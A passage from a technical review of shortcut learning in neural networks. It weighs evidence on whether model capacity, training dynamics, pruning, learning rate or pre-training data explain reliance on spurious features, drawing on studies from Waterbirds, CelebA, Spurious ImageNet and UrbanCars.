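*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) uses a related control, counterfactual retraining, which compares networks trained on clean data with networks trained on data that contain a shortcut. If only the networks trained with the shortcut lack a core feature, the architecture was able to learn that feature. In the vision models tested, no single layer was responsible for the shortcut. Earlier blocks of layers mostly helped to encode the spurious feature, and later blocks mostly accounted for the loss of the core feature.

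### Small networks as shortcut detectors

In *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021) argued that a low-capacity network can learn only superficial patterns. If such a network does nearly as well as a much larger one on a difficult task, the data may contain a shortcut.

They tested this on two image datasets with artificial shortcuts. In coloured MNIST, the colour of a handwritten digit correlates with its label. In a stylised version of Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs, each class has its own texture. The small networks were a linear classifier for the digits and a single four-channel convolutional layer with a linear classifier for the photographs. The large ones were ResNets with 56 and 10 layers. The table shows mean accuracy over 10 runs, in per cent.

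| Dataset and network | Trained and tested without shortcut | Trained and tested with shortcut | Trained with shortcut, tested without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, small | 90.8 | 97.0 | 61.7 |
| Digits, large | 99.6 | 99.9 | 38.4 |
| Photographs, small | 8.5 | 70.1 | 0.7 |
| Photographs, large | 41.4 | 88.0 | 0.5 |

The two digit classifiers were only 2.9 points apart when the shortcut was present, and Dagaev and colleagues interpret such a small gap as a warning sign. But the gap was only 8.8 points on ordinary digits, so an easy task could also produce a small gap without any shortcut.

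The first column of results is the control for capacity. The small digit classifier reached 90.8% without the shortcut, so lack of capacity cannot explain its fall to 61.7% after training on coloured digits. On the photographs, the small network reached only 8.5% even without the shortcut, so it may have been too small for that task, although results from a single training recipe are not enough to prove this.

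Higher capacity did not help on the digits. Training on coloured digits reduced accuracy on ordinary ones by 61 points for the large network and 29 points for the small one.

Dagaev and colleagues also used a small network to help train a large one. If the small network gives image $x_i$'s correct label a probability of $p(y_i \mid x_i)$, the image gets the weight

$$w_i = 1 - p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

in the large network's loss, before rescaling within each batch. For example, an image that the small network classifies correctly with 98% confidence gets a weight of 0.02, while one with 60% confidence gets 0.40. The large network therefore learns mostly from images that the small network finds difficult.

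The experiments covered all 45 pairs of classes in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. In each class, 30% of the training images contained a shortcut, either a short coloured line in one corner or a faint noise pattern. After ordinary training, a ResNet-56 did badly on test images with the wrong class's shortcut. With the weights from a small network, its accuracy was similarly high whether the shortcut was helpful, misleading or absent.

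Weights from a second ResNet-56 worked much less well. Dagaev and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the weights to see how well they identified images with the coloured line. It was right 91.5% of the time with the small network's weights and 70.0% with the ResNet-56's. Because 70% of the images had no line, labelling every image "no line" would also score 70%.

This supports using a small network as a detector when it can learn the shortcut but not the core feature. But small networks can learn more than shortcuts, since the linear classifier learned ordinary digits fairly well. The weighting also helped less for pairs of classes easy to tell apart. Dagaev and colleagues suggest that the small network may have learned useful features for those pairs and given low weights to images without a shortcut.

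### When the data do not distinguish the rules

More capacity cannot help a model choose between two rules that fit the training data equally well. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) describes this problem in a widely used collection of real and fake news. All examples from a given publisher have the same label, so a model can score well by recognising the publisher's style.

In that study, a pre-trained transformer used the shortcut more effectively than a linear model that only counted words. The transformer ranked articles almost perfectly on data like its training data. When publisher style no longer predicted the label, its average precision, a measure of ranking quality, fell 2.5 times as much as the linear model's. The two models also differ in architecture and pre-training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of capacity. Still, it shows that a more capable model can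 do worse when the training data contain no counterexamples of the kind Tu and colleagues found important.

### The same model at different levels of imbalance

*When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, 2026) kept the models and the amount of data fixed and varied the strength of the shortcut. Each input was a list of five integers from 0 to 19. The label was whether their sum was even or odd, and the shortcut was whether the largest integer was even or odd.

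For the list 4, 7, 18, 1, 10, the sum is 40 and the largest number is 18. Both are even, so the shortcut gives the right answer. For 3, 8, 15, 2, 6, the sum is 34 but the largest number is 15, so the shortcut is wrong. The shortcut depends on only one of the five numbers that the core rule uses.

The models were transformers with one or two layers and one or two attention heads per layer. Attention heads determine which input positions a model draws information from. Chou and Hoang trained each model on 16,384 lists for 15,000 passes, in 30 runs with different random seeds. They varied $r$, the share of training examples where the shortcut gives the right label. At $r = 0.5$, the shortcut is no better than guessing.

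The models were tested on 2,048 lists for which the shortcut always gives the wrong answer. Accuracy was checked every 100 passes, and a run counted as successful if it reached 100% at any check.

| Model | $r = 0.5$ | $r = 0.7$ | $r = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

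The smallest model learned the rule in 10 of 30 runs at $r = 0.5$ but in none at $r = 0.9$. Only the mix of training examples had changed, so an inability to represent the rule cannot by itself explain the failures at $r = 0.9$. With $r$ at 0.7 or above, the one-layer models averaged 90–100% accuracy where the shortcut worked and 1–20% where it did not. Nearly all still relied on the shortcut after 15,000 passes.

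Failure on balanced data does not prove that a model lacks capacity. The model with two layers and two heads failed in all 30 runs at $r = 0.5$ but succeeded in 23 of 30 runs at $r = 0.9$.

Chou and Hoang found a similar pattern when the shortcut was the parity of the first number instead of the largest. The two-layer, two-head model's success rate again rose from 0% to 77%. The one-layer models did best at $r = 0.7$, with success rates of 23% and 33%, and fell to 7% and 3% at $r = 0.9$.

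### The proposed gradient mechanism

Chou and Hoang suggest that a strong shortcut can help a two-layer model because the model learns it quickly. At $r = 0.9$, the loss on the majority examples soon approaches zero, so those examples contribute little to the gradient. The model still gets the minority examples wrong, so their gradients remain large.

On this account, the second layer can learn the core rule from these gradients while the first still computes the shortcut. In a one-layer model, the two rules compete for the same parameters. At $r = 0.5$, the shortcut is right only half the time, so the loss on the examples that fit it never gets close to zero and the process never starts.

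If a small model lacks the capacity to hold both the shortcut and the core rule, that limit could matter only during training, because a model that has learned the core rule no longer needs the shortcut. Limited capacity may therefore prevent training from reaching a solution that the small model could represent.

To examine the mechanism, Chou and Hoang compared the average gradient on examples that fit the shortcut with the average gradient on examples that contradict it. At the end of training with $r = 0.9$, the gradient on the contradicting examples was 8.8 times as large as the gradient on the fitting examples in the smallest model, and 16.8 times as large in the largest. In the smallest model, the two gradients pointed in almost exactly opposite directions.

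Even with a factor of 8.8, the examples that contradict the shortcut produce little overall push towards the core rule, because they make up only 10% of the training set. Their total contribution is about 0.1 × 8.8 = 0.88, compared with 0.9 × 1 = 0.90 in the opposite direction from the rest. The two nearly cancel, as expected in a model that has stopped improving. The larger factor in the two-layer model was measured at the end of training, so it could be a result of learning the rule rather than a cause.

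Attention measurements also fit this account. At $r = 0.9$, the smallest model directed about 99% of its attention to the largest number. The largest model directed 22% of its attention there in successful runs and 62% in unsuccessful ones. Chou and Hoang describe this evidence as correlational and leave direct tests of the cause to future work. One such test would be to limit the minority examples' gradients during training and see whether two-layer models still learn the rule.

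### Exceptions to the effect of depth

The number of layers needed depends on the task. When the integers ranged from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 19, the model with two layers and two heads succeeded in all 10 runs at every value of $r$, including 0.5. The smallest model succeeded in 5 of 10 runs at $r = 0.5$, 8 at 0.7 and 1 at 0.9.

Chou and Hoang also tested two tasks with three classes, where the label was the remainder after dividing the sum by 3. A shortcut agrees with such a label one third of the time by chance. When the shortcut was the remainder of the first number, the model with two layers and two heads succeeded in 93% of runs at $r = 0.15$, in none at $r = 0.33$ and in 90% at $r = 0.5$. Imbalance in either direction seemed to help, but at $r = 0.15$ the test is less demanding because 85% of the training examples resemble the test set.

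When the shortcut was the remainder of the largest number, the smaller model did better. The model with one layer and one head succeeded in 50% of runs at $r = 0.5$, while no two-layer model exceeded 27% at any ratio. Chou and Hoang have no explanation for this reversal, and they describe the capacity threshold as the finding least likely to carry over to other settings.

Training settings also affected the results. Raising weight decay, a form of regularisation, from 0.1 to 0.4 on the original task reduced the smallest model's success rate at $r = 0.5$ from 33% to zero. A researcher who tried only the higher setting might have concluded that this model could not represent the rule.

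Higher weight decay also made many successes temporary. At $r = 0.9$, the model with two layers and two heads reached 100% in 21 of 30 runs, but only 6 kept the solution. The other 15 went back to relying almost entirely on the shortcut. Since a run counts as successful if it reaches 100% even once, the success rate overstates how many models remain reliable.

Chou and Hoang changed the mix of examples but not the number, and they did not test subsampling or reweighting. Their results therefore do not overturn the finding by Sagawa and colleagues that subsampling helped large models on CelebA.

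### Features that are easier to extract

Sagawa and colleagues noted that a network may rely on a shortcut because it is easy to compute. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract and use it.

They built inputs with 100 dimensions from a shortcut value $z_s$ and a core value $z_c$:

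$$x = \alpha_s w_s z_s + \alpha_c w_c z_c .$$

The vectors $w_s$ and $w_c$ have random directions and length 1. Increasing $\alpha_s$ makes the shortcut more prominent in the input without changing how well it predicts the label. Shortcut bias is how much more a model relies on the shortcut than the best possible classifier does.

Hermann and colleagues found that networks preferred a shortcut to a more predictive core feature when the shortcut was prominent enough. In one setting, where the shortcut had a predictivity of 0.85 and the core feature 0.90 but the shortcut's scale was 64 times as large, deeper networks had more shortcut bias. They also varied width but stated no trend for it.

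Linear models had little shortcut bias, but a single hidden layer with a non-linear activation function was enough to produce it. The core feature in these experiments was easy for a linear model to extract, so the result need not contradict the idea that small networks mainly learn shortcuts. Dagaev and colleagues' detector relies on the core feature being too complex for the small network.

Hermann and colleagues also analysed two-layer networks in the limit of large width. Under several approximations, a network with ReLU activations is more sensitive to the feature with the larger value of $\alpha\mu$, where $\alpha$ is the feature's scale and $\mu$ increases with its predictivity. A predictivity of 0.90 corresponds to a $\mu$ of about 1.28, and 0.85 to about 1.04. The network would therefore be more sensitive to the shortcut once the shortcut's scale was more than about 1.24 times the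 core feature's. The theorem shows which feature the network prefers, but not how strong that preference is in practice. Because it applies in the wide-network limit, it also cannot be used to compare networks of different widths.

Availability also mattered for images. The researchers trained ResNet-18 on versions of Waterbirds in which the bird's predictivity was 0.99 and the background's varied. The network was more sensitive to the background than an optimal classifier would be. Removing parts of the background or its colour improved accuracy on birds whose background pointed to the wrong label. The network's capacity stayed the same, so a failure on the original images does not show that it was too small to recognise the birds.

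### Why gradient descent can learn the shortcut first

Several recent proofs describe how training can favour the shortcut even when a network can represent both rules. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, used the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of how a network's outputs change during training. In the limit of infinite width, the kernel stays constant and the outputs can be separated into components that are learned independently. With a squared-error loss, the remaining error in a component with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ shrinks in proportion to

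$$e^{-\eta \lambda_i t},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $t$ is training time. Suppose the shortcut has an eigenvalue of 10 and the core feature an eigenvalue of 1. When $\eta t = 0.5$, less than 1% of the shortcut's error remains, compared with about 61% of the core feature's.

Lim and colleagues proved that, in linear networks, features of larger clusters in the data have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns a shortcut shared by most examples faster. The shortcut can also keep more influence after training when the examples within each cluster vary. They observed the same effects experimentally in a ResNet-18, but they did not compare networks of different widths in their theory.

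In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analysed a two-layer non-linear network. Each input has $d$ coordinates equal to 1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two coordinates differ (XOR), while the third coordinate agrees with the label in all but a minority of examples, whose share is $\lambda$.

The theorem covers networks with between about $\log^5 d$ and $d^C$ hidden neurons, for a large constant $C$. When the data contain a shortcut, such a network has close to 100% accuracy on the majority and close to zero on the minority after the training time in which it would otherwise learn XOR. A lack of capacity cannot explain this failure, because four hidden neurons are enough to compute the XOR rule exactly and these networks have many more.

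The network learns the shortcut faster at first because it can detect it from one coordinate, while XOR requires two together. The initial gradient towards the XOR rule is smaller by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{d}$. Once the network classifies the majority confidently, the gradient shrinks and the XOR feature grows very slowly.

The result holds for every width in the range, so widening the network within that range does not prevent the failure. The theorem does not show that wider networks rely more on the shortcut. It also requires a minority share far below $1/\log d$, so the share must shrink towards zero as the number of coordinates grows.

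With a larger minority, simulated networks of 10 neurons eventually learned XOR but kept the shortcut in separate neurons. LaBonte and Muthukumar also derived an approximate time at which the core feature overtakes the shortcut in a simplified model with one neuron:

$$\tau^* = \frac{\ln\!\big(\sqrt{\gamma^*}/s_0\big)}{2\lambda(1-\lambda)\gamma^*}, \qquad \gamma^* = \ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

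Here $s_0$ is the core feature's initial strength, and $\tau^*$ is the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate. If $s_0$ is 0.001, $\tau^*$ is about 18 with a 10% minority and 84 with a 1% minority. If training stopped at 50, the same model would have learned the core feature with the 10% minority but not with the 1% minority.

These simulations differ from the parity experiments, where two-layer transformers did worst on balanced data. The networks and core rules are different, and LaBonte and Muthukumar used new examples at every step instead of a fixed training set. It is therefore unclear when a larger minority makes the core rule easier to learn.

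### What pruning does to small groups

Pruning shrinks a trained network by removing some of its parameters. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) found in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* that networks with very different numbers of weights could have similar overall accuracy but behave differently on a small subset of images. They called these images Pruning Identified Exemplars.

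*Balancing Act* (2023) cites Hooker and colleagues' work from 2019 and 2020 as evidence that pruned models often do much worse on some subgroups, even when their overall accuracy is comparable. Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, attribute such differences to the size of each group's gradients and its distance from the decision boundary.

*Balancing Act* reduced the differences between groups by changing how pruned models were trained. Its method limits how much more accuracy each group can lose than the model as a whole. If a pruned model can perform more evenly across groups after different training, its size alone does not account for the original disparity, so the disparity is not enough to show that the minority groups need the missing capacity.

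Removing parameters can even improve robustness. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) searched a trained network for a subnetwork that relied less on spurious features. On CelebA, the method worked best when it removed about 40–50% of the parameters. Average accuracy changed little until 70% were removed, beyond which both average and worst-group accuracy fell.

These experiments do not show how a small network would perform if trained from scratch. A pruned network keeps features that the larger network learned, and its performance depends on which parameters remain.

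Some forms of compression do not reduce the number of parameters. Zawish and Davy (2026), in *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP*, removed half of the image patches that a vision-language model processes. Across eight datasets, five of six standard methods of doing this changed worst-group accuracy by about 7% or less on average, relative to the full model. The sixth, which kept the patches most similar to a text description, reduced it by 36.7%. The model keeps all its parameters, so such a loss is not evidence that it has too little capacity.

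### Large learning rates

The learning rate controls how much the parameters change at each training step. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* that higher learning rates made networks both more robust to spurious correlations and easier to prune. They removed 10% to 90% of the network and measured how much accuracy remained on test data without the spurious correlation. The pattern appeared on several artificial datasets and on CelebA and Waterbirds, with architectures ranging from small fully connected networks to a vision transformer.

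Their explanation resembles Chou and Hoang's. A network first learns the shortcut, and a large learning rate quickly makes its predictions more confident. Confidently wrong predictions on minority examples then produce very large losses.

Suppose a network choosing between two classes gives the shortcut's label a logit $k$ higher than the other label's. The loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-k})$ when the shortcut is right and $\ln(1 + e^{k})$ when it is wrong. The table shows the case where the shortcut is wrong on 2.5% of examples.

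| Lead $k$ | Loss when shortcut is right | Loss when shortcut is wrong | Minority's share of total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.313 | 1.313 | about 10% |
| 5 | 0.007 | 5.007 | about 95% |

The minority dominates the loss in the second case even though its examples have no extra weight. Barsbey and colleagues suggest that the resulting large updates disrupt the parts of the network that compute the shortcut. ResNet-18 models that were more accurate on test data without the spurious correlation also tended to have a higher peak in the minority's share of the loss. This supports the explanation but does not prove it, because the learning rate also affects training in other ways.

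The learning rate can rise only so far, and Barsbey and colleagues excluded rates that made training unstable or sharply reduced accuracy. They varied the learning rate rather than model size, so they did not show that small models can match large ones. But their results make it risky to compare sizes at a single learning rate, as Pham and colleagues did. A small model that relies on the shortcut at one rate may learn the core feature at another.

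## Is the advantage of large models due to their size or to their pre-training data?

For image models, the pre-training data usually matter more than size. Pre-training the same network on a larger, more varied dataset often makes it rely much less on shortcuts, while enlarging the network and keeping the same data usually brings a small or unreliable benefit. The clearest exception is a set of transformers that improved greatly with size on Waterbirds, but only after pre-training on the larger of two datasets.

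### How size and data become entangled

Developers usually train larger models for longer, on more or better data, and with higher-resolution images. If larger released models do better on the worst group, any of these differences could be the reason. The figures below are invented worst-group accuracies, in per cent, for ten released models.

| | 400 million training images | 2 billion training images | Average of five models |
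|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60 (four models) | 75 (one model) | 63 |
| Large | 59 (one model) | 74 (four models) | 71 |

The large models are 8 points better on average, but only because four of the five had the bigger pre-training dataset, compared with one of the five small models. With either dataset, the large models are one point worse than the small ones.

Pham and colleagues compared pre-trained networks with networks trained from scratch. Their results suggested that pre-training is important, but did not show which property of the pre-training data helps. Finding this out requires comparing the same networks after pre-training on different data.

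### Six networks and two pre-training datasets

In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022) came close to such a design. They used ERM to fine-tune two versions of each of six networks on Waterbirds, one pre-trained on ImageNet-1k (1.3 million images) and the other on ImageNet-21k (12.8 million images). Three of the networks were vision transformers, which split an image into patches and let each patch use information from all the others. The other three were BiT (Big Transfer) models, which are convolutional networks based on ResNet and combine information from neighbouring parts of the image. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

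| Network | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-21k | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, tiny | 5.6 | 41.8 | 71.7 | 29.9 |
| Transformer, small | 21.8 | 46.7 | 85.5 | 38.8 |
| Transformer, base | 86.1 | 44.6 | 89.3 | 44.7 |
| BiT R50x1 | 23.5 | 63.5 | 75.1 | 11.6 |
| BiT R101x1 | 42.5 | 64.9 | 77.5 | 12.6 |
| BiT R50x3 | 211 | 60.3 | 80.5 | 20.2 |

After pre-training on ImageNet-21k, larger networks did better in both families. The largest transformer beat the smallest by 17.6 points, and the largest BiT model beat the smallest by 5.4. After pre-training on ImageNet-1k, the middle size did best in both families. The largest transformer was only 2.8 points better than the smallest, and the largest BiT model was 3.2 points worse than the smallest. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that model size and pre-training data both play a crucial role. Their Waterbirds results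 support the conclusion about data at every model size, but they support the conclusion about model size only after pre-training on ImageNet-21k, the larger dataset.

The tiny transformer pre-trained on ImageNet-21k beat the base transformer pre-trained on ImageNet-1k by 27 points, although it has one fifteenth of the parameters. Architecture also mattered: the small transformer and BiT R50x1 have similar parameter counts, but the transformer was 16.8 points worse when both were pre-trained on ImageNet-1k and 10.4 points better when both were pre-trained on ImageNet-21k. Ghosal and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks have built-in assumptions about images that help when pre-training data are limited.

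A second measure gave similar results. The researchers pasted each bird onto both a water and a land background and counted how often a correct prediction stayed the same when the background changed. For the base transformer, it stayed the same 93.9% of the time after pre-training on ImageNet-21k and 71.9% after pre-training on ImageNet-1k. Among the ImageNet-1k models, consistency did not rise steadily with size in either family.

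The tiny transformer's weakness may have a different cause from the others'. It was the only ImageNet-21k network that did not fit the whole training set, reaching a training accuracy of only 81.6% on the worst group. Ghosal and colleagues attribute this to its small capacity, but the length of training may also have contributed. In their tests, the small transformer's accuracy on minority examples kept rising until about 50 passes through the data, although its average accuracy levelled off after 30. They did not report a similar test for the tiny transformer.

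They also removed increasing numbers of waterbirds on land from the fine-tuning data. When they removed 90%, leaving five or six images, BiT R50x1 fell almost to chance. The small transformer also got worse, but less sharply. Both had been pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, so how well a model learns from rare counterexamples can depend on its architecture as well as on its size and pre-training.

The comparison between datasets isn't perfectly matched. The two versions of each transformer also differ in data augmentation, the random changes made to images during training. ImageNet-21k has many more categories than ImageNet-1k as well as more images, so Izmailov and colleagues' warning about bird species in large pre-training sets applies here.

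Size also helped on a CelebA task. The label was whether a person has grey hair, and 80% of the grey-haired people in the training set were men. With ImageNet-21k pre-training, worst-group accuracy rose with model size from 88.6% to 94.1% for the transformers and from 87.7% to 89.8% for the BiT models. The exact gain for the transformers is uncertain because the tiny transformer's result had a standard deviation of 3.9 points over three runs.

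### Shortcuts in ImageNet itself

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) tested dozens of ImageNet classifiers on shortcuts learned from ImageNet. Their dataset, Spurious ImageNet, has 75 photographs for each of 100 classes. Each photograph contains the shortcut but not the object, such as a bird feeder without a hummingbird.

For each class, they used AUC to measure how well a classifier's score for that class separates genuine photographs from those with only the shortcut. A classifier that ignores the shortcut should have an AUC close to 1. The table gives the average AUC over the 100 classes for three families of convolutional network. M, B, L and H stand for medium, base, large and huge.

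| Network | ImageNet-1k only | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-21k only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.802 | 0.892 | 0.939 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 | 0.943 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.848 | 0.907 | – |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 0.845 | 0.905 | – |
| ConvNeXtV2-H | 0.867 | 0.919 | – |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 0.846 | 0.892 | 0.919 |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 0.851 | 0.893 | 0.929 |

Moving up one model size changed the score by between −0.003 and +0.022. Pre-training the same network on ImageNet-21k before ImageNet-1k raised it by between 0.042 and 0.107. The smallest gain from extra pre-training data was about twice the largest gain from size.

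The classes in ImageNet-21k may explain much of this. It has separate classes for bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus, so a network learns to classify them instead of using them as evidence for a hummingbird, a flagpole or a koala. Fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k, which lacks those classes, undid part of the improvement, lowering ConvNeXt-L from 0.943 to 0.910.

More images alone did not have the same effect. ConvNeXt networks pre-trained on LAION-2B, about 2 billion captioned web images, scored 0.859 for the base size and 0.858 to 0.879 for the large size. The ImageNet-21k versions scored higher with far less data, although the training methods also differ.

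Neuhaus and colleagues' choice of photographs could exaggerate the benefit of new data. They kept a photograph only if at least two of four ImageNet classifiers, one of them a ConvNeXt-B, wrongly assigned it to the class. The test is therefore harder for networks that tend to make the same errors. But this selection should affect the large ImageNet-1k networks about as much as the small ones, so it does not explain why size made so little difference.

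### Rank correlations across 194 models

In the largest comparison, Sarridis and colleagues tested 194 vision-language models zero-shot. These models were not trained on the training images of CelebA or UrbanCars, so any shortcut they use must come from their pre-training data. The class descriptions for UrbanCars included "a photo of a sedan car" for urban cars and "a photo of a pickup car" for country cars.

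The researchers measured how each property of a model goes with its performance using Spearman's rank correlation. It compares the order of the models on one measure with their order on another. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks and there are no ties among the $n$ models,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} .$$

The result is 1 when the two orders are the same, −1 when they are opposite and about 0 when they are unrelated.

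| Property | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Number of training images | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Number of patches per image | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Patch size | −0.60 | −0.38 | −0.22 |
| Image resolution | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.19 |

All of these correlations are statistically significant except the one between parameter count and performance on UrbanCars. Sarridis and colleagues conclude that as the bias becomes more complex, from one spurious feature in CelebA to two in UrbanCars, model size stops predicting performance but the amount of pre-training data remains useful.

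However, dataset size varies much more than parameter count. The largest dataset has nearly 1,000 times as many images as the smallest, while the largest model has about 57 times as many parameters as the smallest. The models trained on the least data, 13 million unfiltered image-text pairs, can hardly recognise anything. They average 3.8% on ImageNet and 21.2% on the worst group of UrbanCars. A correlation that includes such models does not show that adding data to a dataset of a billion images would help.

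On UrbanCars, the averages for unfiltered data of four sizes suggest that the benefit of more data levels off. Worst-group accuracy was 21.2% with 13 million pairs, 40.7% with 128 million, 62.0% with about a billion and 60.8% with 12.8 billion. On CelebA, however, it rose from 52.7% to 82.1% between the two largest sizes. The models in these averages may also differ in size.

### Matched comparisons of size

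Sarridis and colleagues recognised that the correlations mix several factors, so they also compared models that differ only in image encoder size, using the 11 matched sets. The table shows their results on UrbanCars, in per cent. The encoder sizes run from B (base) through L (large) and H (huge) to g and bigG, and gopt is the largest SigLIP2 encoder. The last column is the change from the smallest encoder to the largest.

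| Family and training data | Resolution | Encoder sizes | Worst-group accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, LAION-2B | 224 | L, H, g, bigG | 72.8, 48.8, 70.0, 78.4 | +5.6 |
| CLIP, CommonCrawl-2.5B | 224 | L, H, bigG | 48.0, 26.8, 55.6 | +7.6 |
| CLIP, MetaCLIP2-2.5B | 224 | H, bigG | 46.1, 52.0 | +5.9 |
| CLIP, MetaCLIP2-2.5B | 378 | H, bigG | 76.8, 31.2 | −45.6 |
| CLIPA, DataComp-1B | 224 | L, H, bigG | 52.8, 79.2, 58.4 | +5.6 |
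| CLIPA, DataComp-1B | 336 | L, H, bigG | 58.4, 78.4, 58.4 | 0.0 |
| SigLIP, WebLI-10B | 256 | B, L | 61.6, 36.8 | −24.8 |
| SigLIP, WebLI-10B | 384 | B, L | 67.2, 56.8 | −10.4 |
| SigLIP2, WebLI-10B | 256 | B, L, gopt | 82.4, 34.4, 50.4 | −32.0 |
| SigLIP2, WebLI-10B | 384 | B, L, gopt | 78.4, 38.4, 73.6 | −4.8 |
| SigLIP2, WebLI-10B | 512 | B, L | 77.6, 52.0 | −25.6 |

Comparing every pair of sizes within each set gives 26 comparisons. On ImageNet, the larger model scored 2.63 points higher on average and did better in 25 comparisons. On the worst group of CelebA, it scored 0.56 points lower on average and did worse in 16. On UrbanCars, it scored 4.22 points lower on average and did better in 12 comparisons, worse in 13 and the same in one.

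### Is the loss on UrbanCars real?

Sarridis and colleagues say that scaling reduces worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, but their results are better evidence that size brings no reliable benefit than that it does harm. If size had no effect and the comparisons were independent, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 10 would occur about 33% of the time. The 12 to 13 split on UrbanCars shows no consistent direction.

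The comparisons are not independent either, since each model can appear in several of them. For example, the H model trained on LAION-2B, which has an unusually low UrbanCars accuracy of 48.8%, appears in three. Using only the smallest and largest model in each set leaves 11 comparisons, with four gains, six losses and one tie. The average loss rises to 10.8 points, but its standard error is about 5.5 points. This standard error understates the uncertainty, because some sets share the same model family and training data at different resolutions.

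Most of the loss comes from two related families, SigLIP and SigLIP2. The nine comparisons within these families average a loss of 14.9 points, while the other 17 average a gain of 1.5. All the SigLIP and SigLIP2 models were trained on WebLI-10B, and only their sets include a base-size encoder, so the cause could be the family, the data or the step from base to large. The loss did not continue with size in the two SigLIP2 sets that have a third encoder, where accuracy rose by 16 and 35 points from the large encoder to the largest.

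Sampling noise in the test images cannot explain such swings. Almost all the UrbanCars figures are multiples of 0.4 points, as they would be if the worst group had 250 images. With 250 images, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about 3 points. But each set has only one model of each size, and the study does not measure how much results vary between training runs of the same model, so one unusual run could account for a large part of the difference in any one comparison.

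The wording of the class descriptions adds uncertainty. A zero-shot model has had no training on the task to correct a slight general preference for "country", which could cause errors on many urban cars even if the model recognises cars well. When Sarridis and colleagues used 80 standard sentence templates instead of their own, the correlation between parameter count and UrbanCars accuracy rose from 0.05 to 0.19. In the original analysis, a correlation of 0.19 for image resolution was significant at the 1% level. The finding that size is unrelated to robustness on UrbanCars therefore depends partly on the prompts.

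The relationship also varies with the number of shortcuts that point to the wrong label:

| UrbanCars images | Correlation with parameter count | Correlation with data size |
|---|---|---|
| Both shortcuts match the label | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Background conflicts | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Second object conflicts | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Both conflict | 0.16 | 0.54 |

Sarridis and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at exploiting context, which helps them when the context agrees with the label. This would explain why the correlation weakens as more shortcuts conflict. But the correlation is still positive in the last row, so across the whole collection larger models tended to do better on those images too, though by less.

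### How much does curation help?

Curation means selecting better examples from a large pool, for instance by keeping only images whose captions describe them well. Sarridis and colleagues report that curated data can raise worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars by up to 25 points over uncurated data of similar size. This figure is the difference between two averages, 78.7% for models trained on the curated DFNDR-2B and 54.1% for models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, which they describe as unfiltered.

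These averages cover different kinds of model. DFNDR-2B's developers introduced it together with MobileCLIP2, a family of compact models that averages 80.1% on UrbanCars. The high average may therefore come as much from the architecture as from the data. DFNDR-2B also combines filtering with a process called dataset reinforcement. Models trained on DFN-2B, which is filtered in the same way but not reinforced, averaged only 62.8%, about the same as the 62.2% for the loosely filtered LAION-2B.

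Encoder size also affects the CommonCrawl average of 54.1%. The two base-size CLIP models trained on that dataset reached 70.8% and 69.2%, while the three larger ones reached 48.0%, 26.8% and 55.6%. With only the base-size models, the gap to DFNDR-2B would be about 9 points instead of 25.

A fairer test compares the same kind of model across datasets. The researchers list base-size CLIP encoders with two patch sizes, whose worst-group accuracies on UrbanCars are as follows:

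| Training data | Selection | Patch size 16 | Patch size 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI-400M | curated | 51.2 | 29.6 |
| LAION-400M | loosely filtered | 66.4 | 52.0 |
| MetaCLIP-400M | curated | 71.2 | 54.4 |
| DataComp-1B | filtered | 61.2 | 70.4 |
| LAION-2B | loosely filtered | 67.2 | 66.0 |
| CommonCrawl-2.5B | described as unfiltered | 70.8 | 69.2 |

Curation had no consistent effect in these comparisons. Models trained on DataComp-1B did 9.6 points worse than those trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B with smaller patches, and 1.2 points better with larger ones. The biggest gap between datasets of equal size, 20 to 25 points, was between MetaCLIP-400M and OpenAI-400M, although both are curated and MetaCLIP's selection method was designed to reproduce the make-up of OpenAI's data. More data from the same source helped with larger patches, where going from LAION-400M to LAION-2B added 14 points,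 but it added less than one point with smaller patches. Image resolution may differ between some of these models, so the comparison is approximate.

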